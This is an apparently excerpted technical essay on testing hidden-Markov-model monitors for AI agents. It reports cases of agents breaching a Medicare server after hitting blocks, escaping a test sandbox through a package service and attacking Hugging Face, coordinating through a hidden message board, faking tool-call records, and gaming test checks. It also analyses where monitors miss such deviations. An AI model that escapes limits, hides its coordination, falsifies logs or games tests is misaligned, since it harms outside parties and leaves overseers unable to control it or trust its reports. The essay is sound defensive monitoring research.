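To fit an HMM, an operator has to know which agents are running and which of their sessions count as ordinary. IT Brew, a technology news site, reports a November survey of 525 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Of these, 43.6% had difficulty defining normal agent behaviour, yet 87% of security teams said their organisation had mostly or fully put behavioural baselining into operation. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30% gave both answers. The second question may have covered users and computer systems as well as agents, which would explain some of the overlap.

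Abnormal AI, which produced the survey, sells behavioural detection software and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The news report doesn't give the wording of the questions or say how the company chose the respondents. The 43.6% figure is therefore a sign that the problem is common among those asked, but not a reliable estimate for all large organisations. Patricia Titus of Abnormal AI blames poor inventories of agents and unclear responsibility for them, and choosing a different statistical model would fix neither.

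### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on an Australian government site for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server through the public reporting page, without a password. According to OpenAI's email to the agency, the agent read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

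OpenAI had identified the breach by 12 August, through a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs, and told the agency on 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will examine why its own systems missed the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's review of possible incidents covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. A cheap model that could pick out the sessions that need review would be useful.

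We can only reason about whether an HMM could have done so, because no one has published a test of one on this session. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Australia's prime minister says the agent met blocks and found a way around them. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that a monitor should treat a refusal followed by another attempt as a red flag. But agents doing web research probably often meet paywalls, broken links and download limits, then try another source. If the sessions used to fit the HMM contain many such cases, it would score this pattern as normal, and a rule that flagged the pattern would cause many false alarms.

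The test file would probably stand out more, because a research agent rarely has a reason to create files on someone else's server. Suppose the HMM gives each of four intrusion steps a surprise of 6.9 and the other steps average 0.9. In a 60-step session, the four steps raise the score by 0.40, well above the margin of 0.23 that gave a 1% false-alarm rate in the earlier example. In a 300-step session, they raise it by only 0.08. A score over a short window would help in the longer session.

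These figures assume that the symbols distinguish an ordinary page request from one that runs a command on the server. If both are encoded as "web request", the whole intrusion could look like routine research. An encoder that recognises the command has already done most of the detection, and a simple rule against running commands on outside servers could then raise the alert without an HMM.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

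In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The test, called ExploitGym, asks each agent to attack a target program through a specified vulnerability. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet, but they got out by exploiting Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

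An HMM fitted to office work would assign a low probability to almost every ExploitGym session, because the agents are supposed to look for weaknesses and run exploits. It would therefore flag thousands of authorised sessions. An HMM fitted to earlier ExploitGym sessions would treat exploits as normal, so it would have to detect deviations from where the agents aimed them or how they used Artifactory. The table gives plausible judgements about actions in both incidents, not measured probabilities.

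| Recorded action | Where it is probably rare | Where it is probably common |
|---|---|---|
| Trying another route after a refusal | Short, routine tasks | Web research |
| Creating a test file on an outside server | Web research | Cyber evaluations with a remote target |
| Scanning a network for open ports | Office work | Cyber evaluations |
| Creating directories in the package service | Sessions that only install packages | Agents on the message board |
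| Using someone else's exposed password or token | Cyber evaluations that stay within their limits | Agents attacking Hugging Face |

The directories are the most promising sign in this case, because agents wrote their messages in directory names, whereas an agent installing software would normally only download packages. The model's symbols would have to distinguish these two actions. The transcripts were often millions of tokens long, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. A score averaged over a whole session would therefore be weakest in the sessions where the deviation was most likely.

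Recent records would have been a poor baseline. Agents had been leaving one another messages in Artifactory since May, and probing of infrastructure beyond the task's limits became more common during part of the main model's training. An HMM fitted to those sessions could have learned some of this behaviour as normal. Later Artifactory records were even less suitable. METR examined a July 20 copy of one Artifactory storage area, which held about 20 million files and directories. On an initial inspection, fewer than 5% of the entries that were not messages looked like legitimate use.

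Whether joining the attack counts as unusual also depends on the comparison group. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% of the agents in the test joined, so joining was unusual overall. But over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined, so staying out was unusual in that group.

OpenAI's existing security tools raised alerts. On June 27, one flagged a port scan inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, after heavy activity made Artifactory unavailable, another alert led staff to discover that agents had gained administrator access. Staff rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed or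 failed to act on several warnings. A better anomaly score would not have helped if the reviewer still judged the activity acceptable for a hacking test.

The alert that led OpenAI to discover its agents' role came on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. It flagged unusual identity and permission requests from accounts associated with Artifactory. These accounts probably vary much less in their ordinary behaviour than an agent trying to hack a program, so an operator might do better by fitting a model to each service account as well as to each agent. An account's model would also combine evidence from many sessions, which an HMM that scores sessions separately cannot do.

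An HMM can score only the actions in the trace it receives, and these traces were not fully reliable. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had successfully faked, so that the command shown was not the one that ran. All the cases it found were small tests, and the steps needed to set up the deception remained visible. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool-use records affected the logs that ultimately reach its monitors. The two statements may refer to different sets of runs.

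The language model in a two-stage system can also misinterpret transcripts. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent under review. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description. The analysis did not make clear that the change was malicious. A follow-up analysis suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

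### Missing false-alarm rates

After studying the incident, OpenAI said that its current monitor, which examines agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. It gives no false-alarm rate. That rate matters because staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. In a test with 20,000 agents, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per session would produce about 20 such alerts and up to ten hours of investigation. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that real-time alarms later helped OpenAI notify the state of New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours. This is a single success, and the report doesn't give the number of false alarms.

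Google's documentation and Datadog's account of Mambark also omit false-alarm rates from deployment and any method for measuring them. Without those rates, outsiders can't calculate what share of these systems' alerts are true or whether an HMM would create more work than the existing statistical models. Mambark's 10,000 candidates a day can't be used instead, because that number is in effect an alert budget. The lack of published rates isn't evidence that they are high. Other operators may have published such figures for their own monitors.

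Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of the country's government sites, according to KBC. Readers can't tell how reassuring this is without knowing how often the review would catch such a breach. Google is developing a way for customers to check the accuracy of their own detection rules on past traffic, Help Net Security reports. An operator could use this to measure the false-alarm rate for its own agents, provided someone has checked which of the past sessions were harmless.

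## Measuring detection on real and injected deviations

An operator can measure a false-alarm rate from ordinary sessions, which accumulate as the agent works, but measuring a detection rate takes sessions that contain a deviation, and these are much harder to get. Testers can create injected deviations by writing the deviating steps themselves or splicing them into an existing trace. They can create elicited deviations by building a test that provokes the agent into misbehaving. They can also search the records of ordinary work for natural deviations, which nobody provoked. Elicited and natural deviations are real because the agent itself chose the actions.

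| Deviation | How testers get it | How certain the label is | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | They write or splice in the steps | Nearly certain, including the step where it starts | The detector may notice the splice or the writer's habits |
| Elicited | They tempt or instruct the agent in a test | Good if the test has an objective check | The provocation may change the rest of the agent's behaviour |
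| Natural | They search records of ordinary work | Depends on a reviewer's judgement | Cases are few, and mostly ones that an existing detector could find |

### How each kind can mislead

*Trajectory Guard* injected deviations by using GPT-5 to insert one, two or three invalid steps into good plans. In one example, a step to search for new apps to download follows steps to check a phone customer's roaming charges and add international calling. The testers know exactly which steps are wrong, but the inserted steps are unrelated to the ones around them. When an agent really deviates, earlier steps usually lead up to the deviation and later steps respond to it.

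An HMM may react to the splice itself, because a splice creates a transition at each edge that the agent might never make. Suppose each of these two transitions has a surprise of 6.9 instead of the usual 0.9. Together they add 12 to the session's total, or 0.30 per step over 40 steps. In the earlier example with normal scores, a rise of 0.30 was enough for a 75% detection rate at 1% false alarms. The measured detection rate could therefore be 75% even if the HMM reacted only to the splice. Testers can check for this by splicing harmless steps from other ordinary sessions into a control group. If the monitor flags 60% of the controls, the splice explains most of the measured detection rate.

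A detector can also spot injected deviations by signs of where their text came from, as Abbasi and colleagues found with fixed attack phrases. *DriftNet* (2026), a paper on detecting hijacked agents, cautions that a single language model wrote all its sessions. Its detector may have learned that model's style, so the results don't establish anything about real agents' traffic. An HMM doesn't use the wording, but it could still learn how a generator tends to order steps.

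Natural deviations avoid these problems, but the known ones can be a biased sample because existing detectors find some kinds more often than others. Suppose an agent commits 100 natural deviations, of which 50 involve unusual actions and 50 look routine. An older detector has found 40 of the unusual ones and 5 of the routine ones. A new HMM catches 80% of unusual deviations and 10% of routine ones, so its true detection rate is 45%. Tested on the 45 known cases, it would appear to catch about 72%.

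*RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agents that game their tests, describes METR's MALT dataset, which contains sessions with natural or prompted misbehaviour, as well as reviewed benign sessions. Testers could score the natural and prompted sessions separately to see whether prompting makes misbehaviour easier to detect.

### Unprovoked anomalies in OpenClawBench

*OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 31,264 sessions in which agents running on six open-weight models used tools to solve tasks from a public benchmark. Nobody provoked the agents to misbehave. The labels mark sessions in which the agent went wrong along the way, for example by ignoring an error and moving on to a riskier action, or by writing to an external file before checking its information. Of the 31,135 sessions that passed the benchmark's own check, 2,904 (9.3%) had such an anomaly. A monitor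 trained only on failed tasks would have none of these 2,904 sessions in its training data.

The anomalies resemble natural deviations, although they come from benchmark tasks instead of customers' work. Some are just poor work. For example, an agent that commits to an answer on weak evidence may not be doing anything its operator has forbidden.

The labels are a bigger problem. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, assigned them, and two people independently labelled 300 sessions as a check. The two people agreed on whether a session was anomalous in 278 cases (92.7%). Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.621. The model matched the final human label in 280 cases (93.3%), but only 25 of the 300 sessions were anomalous according to those labels, so calling every session normal would have matched 275 (91.7%). Because the model disagreed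 with the final label in 20 sessions, it could have missed anywhere from none to 20 of the 25 anomalies. The 93.3% is therefore little evidence of how many it found.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an anomaly. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 as a detector against the human labels, its F1 rose from 0.286 to 0.557 once the prompt included their guide to the categories. An HMM can't use such a guide and can only flag a session as unusual, so its test results depend on what the labellers counted as an anomaly.

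The dataset would still suit a first trial of an HMM. The public release contains 26,503 sessions, and if the 14.8% anomaly rate in its test portion holds throughout, about 22,600 of them are labelled normal. These sessions are not independent, because the six models probably worked through mostly the same five thousand or so tasks. The release also leaves out sessions that the labelling model could not label with high confidence, which may be the hardest ones. Because the labels are so doubtful, testers would have to reread every session the HMM flagged to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

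### Elicited exploits in Terminal Wrench

*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) added an instruction to computer tasks that told the agent to look for ways to pass the automatic check without solving the task as intended. The dataset has 3,632 traces of successful exploits across 331 tasks and three models, and 2,352 legitimate traces for comparison. In the most common type of exploit, the agent wrote code that passed the tests but contained no real logic. In rarer cases, it replaced system programs. A language model sorted the traces, and people spot-checked the results.

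GPT-5.4 then rated how suspicious each trace looked. Bercovich and colleagues repeated the rating after rewriting the agent's reasoning to remove mentions of hacking, and again after removing all the agent's commentary.

| What remained of each exploit trace | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.97 | 82% |
| Actions, observations and rewritten reasoning | 0.95 | 62% |
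| Actions and observations only | 0.92 | 44% |

Removing the commentary lowered the AUROC only slightly but nearly halved the detection rate. An HMM would have even less information, since it receives only one category per step. Those categories are derived from the actions and observations, so a detector that sees only the categories can't outperform the best possible detector that sees the full actions and observations. Code with no real logic also produces the same categories as a genuine solution, "edit" followed by "run tests". An HMM would probably miss many of these exploits.

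The 44% does not limit or predict how well an HMM would do, though. GPT-5.4 is not the best possible detector, and it had not learned from ordinary sessions how these agents usually work. An HMM fitted to such sessions might flag an agent that ran the tests after far less reading than usual.

The comparison also seems flawed. The average suspicion score of the legitimate traces is identical, to four decimal places, in all three conditions. This suggests that Bercovich and colleagues removed the commentary from the exploit traces but not from the legitimate ones. That difference may have made the exploits easier or harder to detect, and only a test that removes the commentary from both groups would show which.

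The added instruction could also cause an HMM to flag honest sessions, because an agent told to look for loopholes may inspect the checking software more often even if it solves the task legitimately. The dataset's 1,216 sessions in which an agent received the instruction and still produced a legitimate solution are a good control for this. If an HMM flagged them nearly as often as the exploits, it would be detecting the effects of the instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 1,027 of these sessions, so the control would be much weaker for the other two models.

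### A monitor that did worse on real failures

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested one monitor on both injected and real failures of all sorts, such as loops and invented figures, and not only on deviations. The monitor works much like an HMM with a CUSUM, but it predicts the next step with a recurrent network fitted only to healthy runs. It also takes in more than an HMM would, including a numerical summary of each step's text.

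The monitor detected some injected failures better than others. Across nine collections of runs with real tools, it caught between 48% and 100% of loops, but at most 20% of cases where the testers had substituted a wrong document. On one collection, its AUROC was 0.885.

On real failures, the detector had an AUROC between 0.31 and 0.42, so it tended to rank failed runs as more normal than healthy ones. It caught one of three fabrications. It also missed runs in which the agent silently gave up, although a simple check for a missing final answer caught all seven.

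The evidence is too thin to conclude that monitors work on injected failures but not on real ones. One detection out of three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. The monitor was also badly calibrated for these runs, raising false alarms on 36% of healthy ones even after Dubey matched the setting that controls how random the agent's output is. The drop in detection could therefore come from a change in the agent's configuration as well as from the kind of failure.

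Dubey also planned a study of fabrication, which required at least 10 cases. The 55 runs produced only two, so Dubey made no claim about detecting it. Any test that relies on natural deviations risks having too few cases.

### Warnings under a frozen threshold

A tester who adjusts the threshold after seeing the test results will overstate how well the monitor works. *PrefixGuard*, which learns to predict task failures from labelled examples, avoids this by dividing each of four collections of agent sessions into 70% for fitting, 10% for choosing among versions of the model, 10% for setting the threshold and 10% for the final test. It takes the highest risk score from each successful session in the threshold-setting portion and uses these scores to set the threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate. The model and threshold then stay fixed for the final test.

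An alert counts only if it comes before the session's last step. The paper also reports the lead, the share of the session left when the alert arrives, which is set to zero if the monitor misses the failure. The average detection rate was between 56% and 93%, depending on the collection, and the false-alarm rates on the test sessions ranged from 7% to 13%.

In the customer-service collection, all 18 trained versions exceeded the 10% target. Every version used the same split of successful sessions, with 718 for calibration and 718 for testing, so the 18 results are not independent. With samples of this size, the difference between the measured rate and the target has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points from chance alone. One unlucky split could therefore explain why all 18 versions exceeded the target.

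For comparison, the paper includes DeepLog, a detector closely related to an HMM monitor. DeepLog is a neural network fitted only to successful sessions, and it scores a session by the average surprise of its events, each given the few before it. Another detector ignores the order of events and measures how far a session's event counts depart from the usual mix. Both detectors used a 10% target.

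| Collection | DeepLog, false alarms | DeepLog, detection | Event counts, false alarms | Event counts, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 7% | 18% | 11% | 41% |
| Customer service | 12% | 56% | 9% | 100% |
| Tasks with written skills | 10% | 28% | 10% | 100% |
| Command line | 8% | 21% | 7% | 100% |

DeepLog did only slightly better than chance, except in customer service, where its advantage was larger. If 1% of command-line sessions failed, about one in 39 of DeepLog's alerts would be correct. A second likelihood-based detector, LogBERT, caught between 8% and 15% of failures at false-alarm rates between 6% and 10%, which is barely better than flagging sessions at random. These results are discouraging for an HMM, although a task failure is not the same as a deviation and may leave the sequence of actions looking normal.

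Event counts got perfect scores, but on average their alerts came with only 4% to 8% of the session left, or roughly one or two steps. The detection rate doesn't reflect how late they came. Failed sessions in these collections may simply end in a distinctive way, which would make them easy to recognise but would leave the alerts nearly useless as warnings.

*PrefixGuard* did not split its sessions by date, and every task in the test portion also appears in the fitting data. Its results therefore don't show how well a monitor would work on new tasks or after the agent changes, which an operator would need to know.

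### A test for an HMM monitor

An operator could adapt this design to an HMM as follows:

1. Write down what counts as a deviation, how to encode the symbols and which false-alarm rates to test, say 1% and 0.1%.
2. Fit the HMM to the earliest sessions, and use a slightly later batch to choose the number of states and the smoothing constant.
3. Set the threshold on sessions from a later period, after reading the highest-scoring ones to remove any deviations.
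4. Freeze the symbols, the model and the threshold.
5. Run the monitor on ordinary sessions from a later period still, and read every session it flags.
6. Run it on hard negatives.
7. Make some harmless changes on purpose, such as a new model version, harness or tool, and measure false alarms after each one.
8. Run it on injected, elicited and natural deviations, with the controls described above.
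9. Repeat everything with simpler and more complex detectors on the same sessions.

Splitting the sessions by time matters because a random split would put sessions from before and after an update into both the fitting and test data. The monitor would then appear to cope with the update when it had already been fitted on sessions that followed it. In step 5, reviewers need to read only the flagged sessions, because deviations are so rare that missed ones hardly change the count of ordinary sessions.

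Each type of deviation should have its own hard negatives. For an agent that edits its own salary, the hard negative is an authorised payroll edit. Both sessions get the same score, so the HMM's detection rate on the salary edits equals its false-alarm rate on the authorised edits. Mixing hard negatives into the ordinary sessions in arbitrary proportions would hide this, so the operator should report the false-alarm rate on hard negatives separately.

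Dubey's results show why the test should include the planned changes. Dubey calibrated the monitor on an agent running Qwen 2.5 and moved it to one running Llama 3.1, with matching tasks and tools. The monitor then raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs, and its AUROC was 0.527. After recalibration on the Llama agent, the AUROC rose to 0.885. An operator should measure false alarms both with the threshold frozen and with the usual recalibration procedure, since reviewers will have to deal with the alerts that arrive before recalibration takes effect.

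### What to report and compare

An evaluation should report detection rates separately for each type of deviation, at each fixed false-alarm rate. If a monitor catches 95% of mass mailings and 40% of single leaked emails, its overall rate is about 90% when mass mailings make up nine-tenths of the test cases, but about 68% when they make up half.

The detection delay is the number of steps between the first deviating action and the alert. Averaging it over only the detected cases can make a poor monitor look good, because a monitor that catches a tenth of deviations immediately and misses the rest has an average delay of zero. It is more useful to report the share of all deviations caught within 1, 5 and 20 steps, and the share caught before the harm became irreversible.

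Precision should be calculated at several prevalences, using the formula given earlier. In the earlier example, 80% detection and 0.1% false alarms gave a precision of 44% when one session in a thousand contained a deviation. Precision would be 89% at one in a hundred and 7% at one in ten thousand. Naagarajan and Streif reported their results this way. At a 10% false-alarm rate, their detector's precision was 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did.

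Comparing the HMM with simple detectors guards against crediting it for something trivial. The simplest detector is session length. In Naagarajan and Streif's main test, the number of steps alone had an AUROC of 0.716. Their best single detector, which used the agent's internal activations, had 0.787, but this fell to 0.679 once they removed the part of its score that transcript length could explain. Length is also an unstable guide, because transcripts of failed runs tended to be longer in airline tasks but slightly shorter in retail ones.

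Comparing the HMM with a detector based on symbol counts would show whether the order of actions matters, and comparing it with a plain Markov chain would show whether the hidden states add anything. Comparing it with a neural sequence model would show how much the HMM loses by having a short memory. More memory doesn't always help. In *PrefixGuard*, the main model, which tracks order, did better in only 9 of 24 settings than one that averaged over all the steps so far, though the averaging model also had more detailed input.

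A plain rule is also worth including. Dubey wrote a check that recalculates an agent's stated total from the tool results it received. The check caught 60% of failures and flagged none of 63 healthy runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of healthy runs. Adding a check that the agent had made every required call raised the rule's detection rate to 96%.

Every detector runs on the same sessions, so only the sessions where two detectors disagree can help show which is better. Suppose the HMM catches 16 of 20 real deviations, including three that a Markov chain misses, and the chain catches 14, including one that the HMM misses. The comparison then depends on those four sessions. If the two detectors were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 62.5% of the time.

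### How many ordinary sessions

If the monitor raises no alerts on n independent ordinary sessions, the highest false-alarm rate F still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, satisfies:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

To show that F is below 0.1%, the operator needs 2,995 sessions without an alert. The calibration set has to be the same size for the same confidence, but these sessions must be new ones. By the same formula, Dubey's 63 healthy runs without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 4.6%. Another of Dubey's checks, which looks for malformed tool results, flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs, so its false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.16%.

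A good monitor could easily fail such a test. If its true false-alarm rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of raising no alerts in 3,000 sessions. If one false alarm occurs, the operator needs about 4,700 sessions to support the same claim, and if two occur, about 6,300. To give a monitor with a 0.05% rate an 80% chance of passing, the operator needs a test of about 19,400 sessions that allows up to 12 false alarms.

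An agent that runs 10,000 sessions a day produces that many in two days, while one that runs 100 a day takes more than six months. The operator of the slower agent would do better to test a 1% false-alarm rate, which requires about a tenth as many sessions. Whichever rate is tested, each group of hard negatives needs the same number of sessions of its own, and so does the period after each planned change.

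These figures assume independent sessions. If the data contain m attempts at each task, and the correlation between alerts on attempts at the same task is ρ, then a rough formula for the effective number of sessions is:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 20 attempts at each of 150 tasks and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 sessions are worth only about 1,030 independent ones.

### How many deviations

Suppose the monitor detects 16 of 20 real deviations (80%) and 180 of 200 injected ones (90%). The 95% confidence interval for the real deviations is about 56% to 94%, which contains the entire interval for the injected ones, about 85% to 94%.

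These results don't show that injected deviations are a fair substitute for real ones. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.25, so the data are consistent with equal detection rates, but they are also consistent with a large gap. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a detection rate 3 percentage points higher on real deviations to one 32 points higher on injected deviations.

To show that the rates are nearly equal, the operator must choose the largest acceptable difference, then collect enough data for the whole interval to fall within that limit. Suppose the limit is 10 points, both true rates are 85%, and the operator accepts a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that the difference is within the limit. To have an 80% chance of showing that the rates are nearly equal, the operator would need about 220 real deviations and 220 injected ones. Even with unlimited injected deviations,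 the test would need about 110 real ones.

| Goal | Sessions needed |
|---|---|
| False-alarm rate below 0.1%, with no alerts | 2,995 ordinary |
| The same, with an 80% chance of success if the true rate is 0.05% | about 19,400 ordinary |
| Detection rate near 80%, to within 10 points | about 60 deviations of that type |
| Detection rate near 80%, to within 5 points | about 250 deviations of that type |
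| Real and injected rates within 10 points of each other | about 220 of each |

Few operators will have 60 real deviations of any one type. An operator with 20 spread evenly over five types would have four of each, and catching all four would show only that the detection rate for that type is probably above 40%. Even a successful comparison would apply only to the types it included and the threshold it used, and it could not cover natural deviations that nobody has found.

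### Reviewing sessions that raised no alert

The only direct way to look for unknown misses is to read a random sample of the sessions that the monitor did not flag. Suppose the monitor scores 300,000 sessions over 30 days, and 300 of them contain a deviation. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, it catches about 140 of those 300 and misses about 160, as in the earlier example with normal scores.

Reviewers then read 3,000 random unflagged sessions. That sample contains 1.6 of the missed deviations on average and has a 20% chance of containing none. If the reviewers find none, they can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of unflagged sessions contain a deviation. But 0.1% of nearly 300,000 sessions is about 300 missed deviations, so the detection rate could still be as low as 32%. At $20 a session, the review would cost $60,000.

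Reviewers can find more misses by reading a larger share of the suspicious sessions, for example those that a language-model monitor flagged and the HMM did not. They then have to weight each deviation by how thinly they sampled its group, so if they read one in ten of the suspicious sessions, each deviation they find there counts as ten. This usually gives a better estimate, but there could still be many misses among the sessions that neither monitor flagged. If the reviewers read 1,500 of about 285,000 such sessions and found no deviations, up to about 570 could remain.

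Reviewers' mistakes can also distort the estimate by adding far more false misses than there are real ones. If reviewers wrongly judge 1% of ordinary sessions to be deviations, a sample of 3,000 produces about 30 false misses alongside one or two real ones. The two people who labelled OpenClawBench sessions disagreed on 7% of them, so a second reviewer should check every apparent miss. Ideally, they would use evidence from outside the trace, such as asking the user to confirm what they had requested.
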